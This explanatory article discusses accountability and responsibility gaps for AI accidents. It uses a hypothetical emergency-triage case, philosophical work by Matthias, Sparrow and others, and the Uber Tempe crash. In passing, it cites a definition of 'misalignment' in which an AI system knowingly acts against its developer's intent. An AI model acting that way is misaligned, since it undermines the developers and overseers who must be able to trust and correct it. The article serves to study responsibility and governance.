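# Responsibility for AI accidents and failures: accountability frameworks and the risk-management practices of developers

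## What does it mean to be responsible for an AI accident?

Responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) accidents is the question of who must prevent, explain and pay for harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Moral philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers all work on this question, but they often use the same words to mean different things. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found 9,001 incidents in three public databases, recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Several organisations are often responsible for parts of the same system, and each can blame the others after an accident.

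In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A vendor uses the model to build a triage assistant, which ranks how soon a doctor should see each patient based on their symptoms and vital signs. A hospital buys the assistant for its emergency department. One busy night, a patient comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The assistant ranks the patient as low priority, and a nurse accepts the ranking. The patient is having a heart attack, and by the time a doctor sees them four hours later, their heart is permanently damaged.

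The laboratory and the vendor are both developers, a term for anyone who designs or trains a model or builds a system on one. (The term in the European Union's AI Act is "provider".) The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the nurse is the user, who acts on its output. The patient is what Allmendinger and colleagues call an "AI subject", someone affected by the use of the system.

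These roles can shift. A hospital that fine-tunes the assistant, training it further on its own patients' records, also becomes a developer, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote after a public consultation. Commenters disagreed about whether to focus first on developers or deployers. Some favoured developers, who make the early design decisions and know things about the system that nobody else does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers because it thought their decisions matter most to society. NTIA concluded that both should be held accountable. The triage case supports this, since only the developers know which records the model was trained on, and only the hospital knows that one nurse covers the whole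 waiting room at night.

### Accident and misuse

The 9,001 incidents include deliberate abuse as well as accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as harm from unintentional failures that occur even though developers had good intentions and followed "reasonable safety practices". That last condition is hard to apply here because whether anyone followed reasonable practices is usually in dispute. A safer definition is any harm that no person intended, whether or not somebody was careless.

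Misuse differs from an accident because a person intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits the term to cases where a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A nurse who typed in false symptoms to make an enemy wait would be misusing the assistant. When no user asked for the harm, the paper calls it a "mistake" if the system did not recognise that it would cause harm. For example, an AI agent (a system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions) running a power grid might burn out a line that needed maintenance. The paper calls it "misalignment" if the system knowingly acted against the developer's intent, and "knowingly" here includes a bias that the model has merely learned. Structural harms are a separate category, covering harms that arise among many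 people, organisations or systems and that no single correction would have prevented.

Those divisions are based on remedies, since an engineer guards against a hostile user and an unreliable model in different ways. For assigning responsibility to people, mistakes and misalignment both count as accidents because no person wanted the result. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses a language model that gives wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it as its example of accidental harm, which is nearly the same as the triage case.

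Accidents can be hard to separate from deliberate misuse, because an attacker's bad intent does not settle whether the company protected its system well enough. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, and the database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues set such labels aside and applied the AI Act's definitions instead.

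### Four senses of responsibility

Most arguments about the triage case would go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, distinguishes four meanings of "A is responsible for O", adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The sentence can mean that A was a cause of O, had a job or duty concerning O, is legally liable for O, or is morally responsible for O.

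For causation they borrow a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it, one lists conditions that together were enough to cause the harm, then removes one and asks whether the rest would still have been enough. In the triage case, the set might hold the low ranking, the nurse's acceptance of it and a rota that left nobody free to look again. Had any one of them been absent, a doctor would have seen the patient in time. Each is therefore a cause, and so may be the decisions behind them, such as the vendor's choice of the score at which the assistant marks a patient as urgent. The test will usually count the actions of nearly everyone involved as causes, and it does not rank them.

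NHS England has told people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it says readers connect the word with blame and legal liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry can get in the way of learning from accidents. They argue that being a cause is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility but never sufficient for either, so an inquiry can trace causes without accusing anyone.

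Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties of a position. The vendor's role includes testing the assistant, the hospital's includes training its staff, and the nurse's includes checking the ranking against the patient's condition. Porter and colleagues add that a fairly assigned role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose the hospital told the nurse to check every ranking and also to clear each patient in three minutes. The nurse then had a formal duty that no one could carry out, so the question of responsibility shifts to whoever wrote the rota.

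Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often rests on negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Long-established legal tests determine which of these the patient could use, and against whom.

Moral responsibility depends on conditions that a court may never consider. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect from one another. The nurse could have overruled the assistant. But if nobody had warned the staff that it performed poorly on heart attacks without chest pain, the nurse may not reasonably have been able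 to foresee the harm, while an engineer at the vendor who had seen the test results could have.

Responsibility also depends on which occurrence is in question. In an earlier preprint under the same title, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a clinician who is responsible for acting on an AI system's reading of a scan but not for the threshold at which the model learned to flag a scan as high-risk. Similarly, the nurse is answerable for accepting the ranking but not for how the assistant produced it.

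An AI system can have tasks, but it can be ruled out as a responsible party. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues deny that it is a moral agent, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They do count companies and hospitals as moral agents, which looks like special pleading, since a company has no mind either. The 2023 preprint acknowledges that a reason for excluding machines should apply equally to institutions. It answers that a company's moral agency comes down to that of its people, who can choose. This answer works better for a small vendor than for a large laboratory where no one person decided much.

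If someone can be responsible in one of the four senses but not another, it is a mistake to infer one sense from another. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI states that responsibility and liability for decisions based on an AI system should "always ultimately" fall to people or organisations according to their role. The 2023 preprint objects to the "always", because a system may behave in a way that nobody could have expected, and harm can follow even though everyone with a role did their job properly. It is a separate dispute whether such cases leave a true responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for someone responsible when no one meets the conditions.

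### Duties before the harm, answers after it

A duty exists before anything goes wrong. The vendor ought to test the assistant on patients like the hospital's even if no patient ever comes to harm. Risk-management standards, which are published procedures for finding, measuring, reducing and monitoring risks, describe much of this work in detail. Some duties involve sharing information with other organisations. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on what happened in practice so that developers could adjust the system. If the vendor knew about the assistant's weakness with heart attacks and didn't tell the hospital, it failed in its duty on the day of delivery, perhaps months before the patient arrived.

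After an AI accident, people ask who must answer for the harm and to whom. Writers on AI often use a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

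Suppose a health inspectorate looks into the triage case. The hospital hands over its records and explains why it bought the assistant. The inspectors press it on why nobody reviewed the low rankings. Then they reach a judgement, and the hospital may have to stop using the tool. For Bovens, a forum need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave a parliament to apply pressure.

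Under this definition, a vendor that publishes accuracy figures on its website is transparent but may not be accountable, because no specific person or body can question the figures and act on the answer. People also use "accountable" to praise an organisation that behaves openly and fairly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from the mechanism by which someone can hold an organisation to account.

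Accountability differs from liability too. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain that the accountable party steps forward to answer, while the liable party compensates the victim. An insurer could pay the patient in full without anyone explaining the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and asking only who must pay loses much of what is useful in the broader idea of responsibility.

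To apply Bovens's definition to a case, Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For the patient, the difficult question is "to whom". The laboratory has contractual duties to the vendor, and the vendor has them to the hospital, but such duties seldom extend to people who, like the patient, signed neither contract. The patient needs another forum, such as a court or a regulator, with the power to question companies that do not deal with patients directly.

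### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The worry that computers make this kind of answering rarer predates modern AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that increasingly leaves decisions to computers. Her warning drew partly on the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures killed and injured patients. Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for harm they cause through faulty action. Each barrier makes it harder to identify the cause, the fault or the person. Nissenbaum later worked with Cooper and other researchers to update the barriers for machine learning.

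The "many hands" barrier hides the cause of a harm. Teams write software in pieces and build on other people's pieces, so the event nearest to the harm can be far removed from the decision that led to it. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, select the model and monitor it in use, and it also adds the reuse of whole models. The triage assistant is built on a general-purpose model that many people helped make, and a skew in its rankings could have originated at the laboratory or developed at the vendor. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge" and recommend audits at each stage instead of a single one at the end.

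The second barrier is the "bug", which programmers present as inevitable. In 1996 one could often reply that somebody had written a faulty line of code. That reply is harder to make now because general-purpose models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Porter and colleagues call such systems under-specified because they reach their goals without complete instructions, which leaves people less certain about what the systems will do. Nobody at the laboratory or the vendor wrote a rule that an aching jaw is minor, and no one can point to an instruction that the assistant broke.

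Developers can try to avoid blame by calling errors unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. When it misses a tumour, its makers can reply that it is performing as specified and that the patient was among the 6 percent of cases it was expected to get wrong. Cooper and colleagues respond that people chose to accept that error rate, and that the choice may or may not be justified. Once better debugging tools existed, errors that had seemed unavoidable began to look like careless work, and better tests for AI systems could have the same effect.

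The third barrier is blaming the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. In the triage case, a hospital spokesman could truthfully say "The system ranked the patient low," but that statement alone would not identify anyone who can answer for what happened.

The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of AI systems refuse independent audits on grounds of trade secrecy. The hospital's only evidence may therefore be the word "low" on a screen, while the vendor holds its test results and the laboratory knows what data the model was trained on. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to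 keep important information proprietary, and companies seldom volunteer it after a failure. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to the securities filings of the companies involved, the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. Opening the records would only partly help, because even the people who build these models still poorly understand their inner workings.

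When so many people contributed to a harm that blame is hard to assign, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever was best placed to prevent it. Victims then no longer bear the cost of "bad luck", and the liable party has a reason to take extraordinary care. In the triage case, the vendor or the laboratory would probably be liable. The patient could recover money without proving who had been careless, though paying would not in itself oblige either company to explain the ranking.

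## Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an AI system can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On this view, machines that learn will sometimes cause harm that no person had enough control over, and it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator for it. Much of the later philosophical debate about AI accidents responds to this argument.

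### Matthias's argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. **Responsibility requires knowledge and control.** People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. A person who burns down the house while using a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the buyer had no reason to expect it.
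2. **The makers of learning systems lack both.** A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only run test cases and look at the results. Some systems also go on learning in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot get rid of the errors without getting rid of the learning.
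3. **Operators cannot make up for this.** Some systems work too fast for a person to follow, or have information that the operator lacks. Others are useful because no expert is there, such as a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist.
4. **Society will not give these systems up.** Simpler machines, whose every step an engineer can check, cannot do the same work.

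If all four are true, there will be more and more harms for which neither makers nor operators are responsible.

Whether the makers are responsible depends largely on how specific their foresight must be. Matthias requires foresight of the particular error. In a footnote, he dismisses the statistic that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, because it does not guarantee against errors. But suppose the vendor's tests showed that the triage assistant gives a low rank to one in 50 heart attacks without chest pain. The vendor could not have named the patient who would be harmed, but it knew what kind of harm to expect and roughly how often. People usually count that as foresight, just as they do when a driver speeds through a village without knowing who will step into the road.

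Matthias's argument is also weaker for systems that stop learning before delivery. If the vendor had fixed the assistant's weights by then, it could have tested the same system that later ranked the patient. His argument is stronger for systems that keep changing in use and for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed a version of the argument for autonomous weapons. An aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons for the attack, though not ones that justify it. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three possible defendants:

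- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it has learned from experience, holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left home.
- The commanding officer gave the order to deploy. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of stray shells, but orders do not determine what a weapon does if it really chooses its own targets.
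- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

This conclusion applies only to machines with ends of their own. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, and the triage assistant belongs in that category too. But Sparrow also remarks in passing that fighter pilots may rely on an AI display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the display is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The nurse who accepted the assistant's low ranking was in much the same position.

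In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that as robots do more of the work and cause more harm, people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. He calls this the retribution gap. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer, but a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent about it, and in a large team each person bears only a small share of any blame.

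One could object that the lack of punishment is not a problem when nobody is responsible for a harm, since no guilty person has escaped. Danaher grants this, but worries that people who still want to punish someone will find a scapegoat. Experiments on whom people blame offer some evidence of how likely that is.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher are mostly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are at least four gaps, with different causes, and that systems that do not learn can also produce them.

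The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Suppose the vendor tested the assistant thoroughly, the hospital trained its staff and the nurse followed the training, but the assistant failed on a combination of symptoms that nobody had thought to test. Better design might have prevented the harm, yet everyone has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will take less care.

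Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people, whether or not they mean to blame anyone. When the patient asks why they waited four hours, the nurse can only answer that the assistant ranked them low. The nurse does not know why it did, and the vendor's engineers may not know either.

Public accountability is the same duty when a public body owes it to a forum in Bovens's sense, such as an inspectorate. When staff at a public hospital decided who waited, an inspector could question them about it. Much of that discretion now lies with engineers at a private company, who chose the assistant's cut-off score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on welfare systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

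Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, so a gap in it can exist before any accident. The gap can arise because people do not recognise the duty. An engineer at the vendor, for example, may believe that the job is to raise average accuracy and that the hospital is responsible for safety. It can also arise because people recognise the duty but cannot fulfil it. The nurse may know that every ranking needs a check, but have no training in when the assistant fails, or be unable to resist a manager who wants the queue to move.

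### Is the gap only a case of many contributors?

Some critics think AI has little to do with responsibility gaps. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces them to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of such gaps in medicine reveals what health professionals owed their patients before AI arrived. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that investigators of aviation and drug accidents can rarely trace every cause either, but still hold responsible the people who made decisions about design, deployment and oversight.

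This usefully corrects the idea that opaque technology makes everyone innocent. But it doesn't show that the responsibility gap is unreal, because the older cases can contain real gaps too. Long before machine learning, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves say, large bureaucracies produced harms for which no individual deserved blame. Many small faults can also add up to a serious harm, as with pollution, though none of them justifies heavy blame.

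Treating AI accidents as ordinary accidents with many contributors therefore closes the culpability gap only when an investigation finds someone at fault. Even then, the other three gaps stay open. If investigators find a careless engineer, the nurse still cannot explain the ranking, and the inspector may still have no power to question the engineer.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

A stronger reply is that someone chose to release a system they knew to be unpredictable. Simpson and Müller (2015) make this argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They are responding to Sparrow, who compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller answer that when children in the Lord's Resistance Army kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the adults who helped to arm the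 children. It is negligent to give someone a task they are not competent to do, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

The same reasoning counts against Matthias's argument. The vendor may be unable to predict a particular ranking, but it can know that it is selling a system whose errors it cannot predict. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the danger. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main one for a patient who wants someone to answer for the harm.

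What a company knew about its AI system can establish that someone is responsible for the harm it caused. According to Killoran and Park, families of deceased patients allege in a lawsuit that the US insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, that it knew of a 90 percent error rate, and that it counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions. If the allegations are true, how the algorithm works hardly matters, because people chose to keep using a tool they knew was unreliable.

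But taking a risk is not always wrong. Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system must be, given its benefits, the cost of making it safer and who bears the risk. Suppose the tolerance level for a malaria drug allows hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug has failed this standard. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug meets the standard. Likewise, one missed heart attack doesn't prove that the vendor was wrong to sell the assistant. Some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame.

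This could become an easy excuse, since a vendor could call any failure part of the expected error rate. Simpson and Müller, writing about weapons, limit it with two conditions. The people exposed to the new risk must be safer than they would have been without the technology, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A lower average risk is therefore not enough. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and about 20 die. Another reduces it to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and about 11 die, one from the large group and ten from the small one. The second policy saves more lives but fails the first condition, because it puts a minority in greater danger. A triage assistant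 that missed fewer heart attacks overall but more of those without chest pain would have the same defect, which would not be visible in its average accuracy.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this nearly assumes what is in dispute. People still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers know what it means in building a bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also fear that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe that they did all anyone could expect. For a similar reason, courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

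Another question is which party took the risk. *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance* (Chen, 2026) treats AI as an instrument and places primary responsibility on those who deploy and use it, while keeping some obligations for developers. This approach suits a case in which a hospital ignored a warning, but it suits the triage case less well if the vendor knew about the weakness and the hospital did not, because a party cannot knowingly accept a risk that its supplier has concealed.

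This reply closes most of the culpability gap. It also narrows the active responsibility gap, since a company that expects to answer for releasing a system has a reason to test it first. But it leaves both the patient and the inspectorate without an explanation of the ranking.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers propose that people fill the gap by voluntarily taking responsibility. The hospital's chief executive could say that the hospital will answer for whatever the assistant does, even when nobody there has done anything wrong. That would mean meeting the patient, apologising, finding out what happened and fixing the problem. In the military version, a senior officer accepts responsibility for a robot's actions before it is deployed. Danaher discusses a related rule under which senior managers would have "command responsibility" for the robots their company releases,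 as military commanders do for their troops. Announcing the rule in advance would give managers fair warning and a reason to be careful.

This could help the patient a great deal. It can close much of the moral accountability gap if the person who steps forward can get the facts from the vendor. It also helps with active responsibility, because somebody now has the job of preventing a repeat. It closes the public accountability gap only if that person must answer to a body with real powers.

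Accepting responsibility in advance cannot close the culpability gap, because volunteering does not make anyone guilty. Sparrow's objection to punishing an officer for something the officer could not control still has force if the officer agreed to the punishment beforehand. The agreement must also be free. A chief executive with a large salary and the power to withdraw the assistant can reasonably accept this burden, but a nurse whose manager says "you own the ranking" gains a duty without any extra control. The companies that know most about the system may also decline to volunteer.

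### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design the system, and the organisation around it, so that someone can always answer for any harm. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the version published in 2018 by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions.

*Tracking* requires the people and machines, taken together, to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. Doctors think it far worse to miss a heart attack than to make someone with a sprained ankle wait, but an assistant tuned for average accuracy may weight the two mistakes equally. The vendor could retune it, or the hospital could have a second nurse re-examine every patient it ranks as low priority, since the people can do the tracking.

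*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing, deploying or using the system to understand well enough what it can and cannot do, and to be aware that they may have to answer for it and able to fulfil that role. In the triage case, the nurse in the emergency department didn't know about the weakness, and the engineer who did wasn't there. The hospital could have required the vendor to share its test results with a senior doctor, and given that doctor the time and authority to change the cut-off score or switch the assistant off.

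The doctor would not need to understand how the model works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gaps. Someone who knows that the assistant is unreliable for jaw pain can act on that without knowing why, and a full explanation that arrives months after the accident comes too late to prevent it.

This is the only one of the four replies aimed at all four gaps. A well-informed doctor with real authority can fairly be blamed for ignoring a known weakness, can tell the patient about it, can answer an inspector's questions and has a clear duty to act before harm occurs. Nobody would be to blame for harms within a justified tolerance level, though, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable.

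The bigger difficulty is that the conditions rule out many of the systems that worried Matthias. A rural clinic without a pathologist may have nobody who can supervise the cancer program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that many autonomous systems, including some that reprogram themselves, may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Their approach therefore closes the gap partly by excluding certain machines, which Matthias thought society would refuse to give up. Sparrow predicted that armies would come under pressure to remove human operators as combat became faster. A hospital that must cut its waiting times has a similar reason to drop the second nurse.

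### Could the AI itself be responsible?

If no person is responsible, the machine itself might be. Sparrow considers the argument that an intelligent robot would probably have internal states that work like desires, so people might punish it by frustrating them, for example by docking its wages, restricting its liberty or destroying it. In Sparrow's view, these acts would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

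No such argument can be made for a triage assistant. Killoran and Park hold that responsibility requires the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, which AI systems lack. They also hold that treating a system as responsible absolves its designers and the institutions that use it. Danaher adds that manufacturers could have an incentive to make robots seem human so that people blame the robot.

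Giving an AI system legal personality is a separate proposal, because a legal person does not need a mind. Companies, for example, can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. If the assistant were a legal person with its own funds or insurance, the patient could sue it without first working out which of several organisations was at fault.

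Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point to companies as a precedent, but an analogy with Roman slavery law works against them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law dealt with business done by slaves, who were not legal persons. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. Creditors could sue the master for the full debt if the slave had acted on the master's orders, and otherwise up to the value of the fund. The law could therefore hold the master liable without making the slave a legal person. The cap on liability also illustrates a risk of AI personhood. An AI system would own only what a person or company had given it, so a vendor could limit what victims of a risky product recover by giving the system very little money.

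In the United States, AI systems are currently property, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny them personhood. Mukherjee and Chang would keep AI systems as property and use their behaviour as evidence about people. A system's goals would be evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions of what they could foresee, and its safeguards of how much care they took. Giving the system legal personality might make it easier to pay the patient, but it would close none of the four gaps, because a fund for paying claims cannot deserve blame, explain a ranking to a patient or an inspector, or feel bound to prevent the next accident.

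### What a moral gap means for the law

Simpson and Müller note that the law can make someone liable for every failure of a system even if that person is not morally responsible. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and his conclusion that makers who cannot predict a machine's behaviour cannot be liable for it does not follow. Victims can also be compensated when nobody is to blame. In one of Matthias's examples, a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, and society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Danaher lists other ways to compensate victims, including strict liability and rules that make one party liable for what another does.

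The gap does matter where the law requires fault. Danaher, drawing on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, explains that negligence claims usually depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. If nobody could have foreseen how the assistant would fail, the patient may lose the claim for the same reason that nobody can be blamed. Criminal punishment raises a more serious problem, because convicting a blameless engineer to satisfy the public would itself be unjust.

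Compensation also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may pay and carry on as before, and that liability rules do not cover risky conduct unless someone can prove harm. A vendor that sells a badly tested assistant pays nothing if the assistant happens to cause no harm. Legislators who want vendors to test their products, or hospitals to explain a ranking to the patient, have to impose those duties separately.

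## Why does blame fall on the person closest to the system?

Danaher worried that people who want to punish someone for harm caused by a machine will settle on a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the scapegoat is often the person operating the system when it fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing some of the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology.

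Elish's oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, but had kept the reactor running. The operators made a serious mistake, but designers and managers had made it likely.

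In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which cannot work without them, disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. One of them raised the nose when the plane needed to descend to regain speed. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The stall warning also misled the pilots, because it stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. A typical news report concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

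Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, the press called it a computer mistake. The technicians could only have learned of the malfunction from patients who felt pain. The story also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

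### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame for them. The last six seconds went roughly as follows:

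| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches its label between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
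| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Steers left |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its drivers to expect them. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The software gave no warning when the pause began, and when the pause ended, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

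The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

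Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and a television show was streaming to her account for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017 it replaced its two-person crews with single drivers, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Yet its occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in the 11 months to February 2018. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

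The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (*U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death*, Insurance Journal, 2019).

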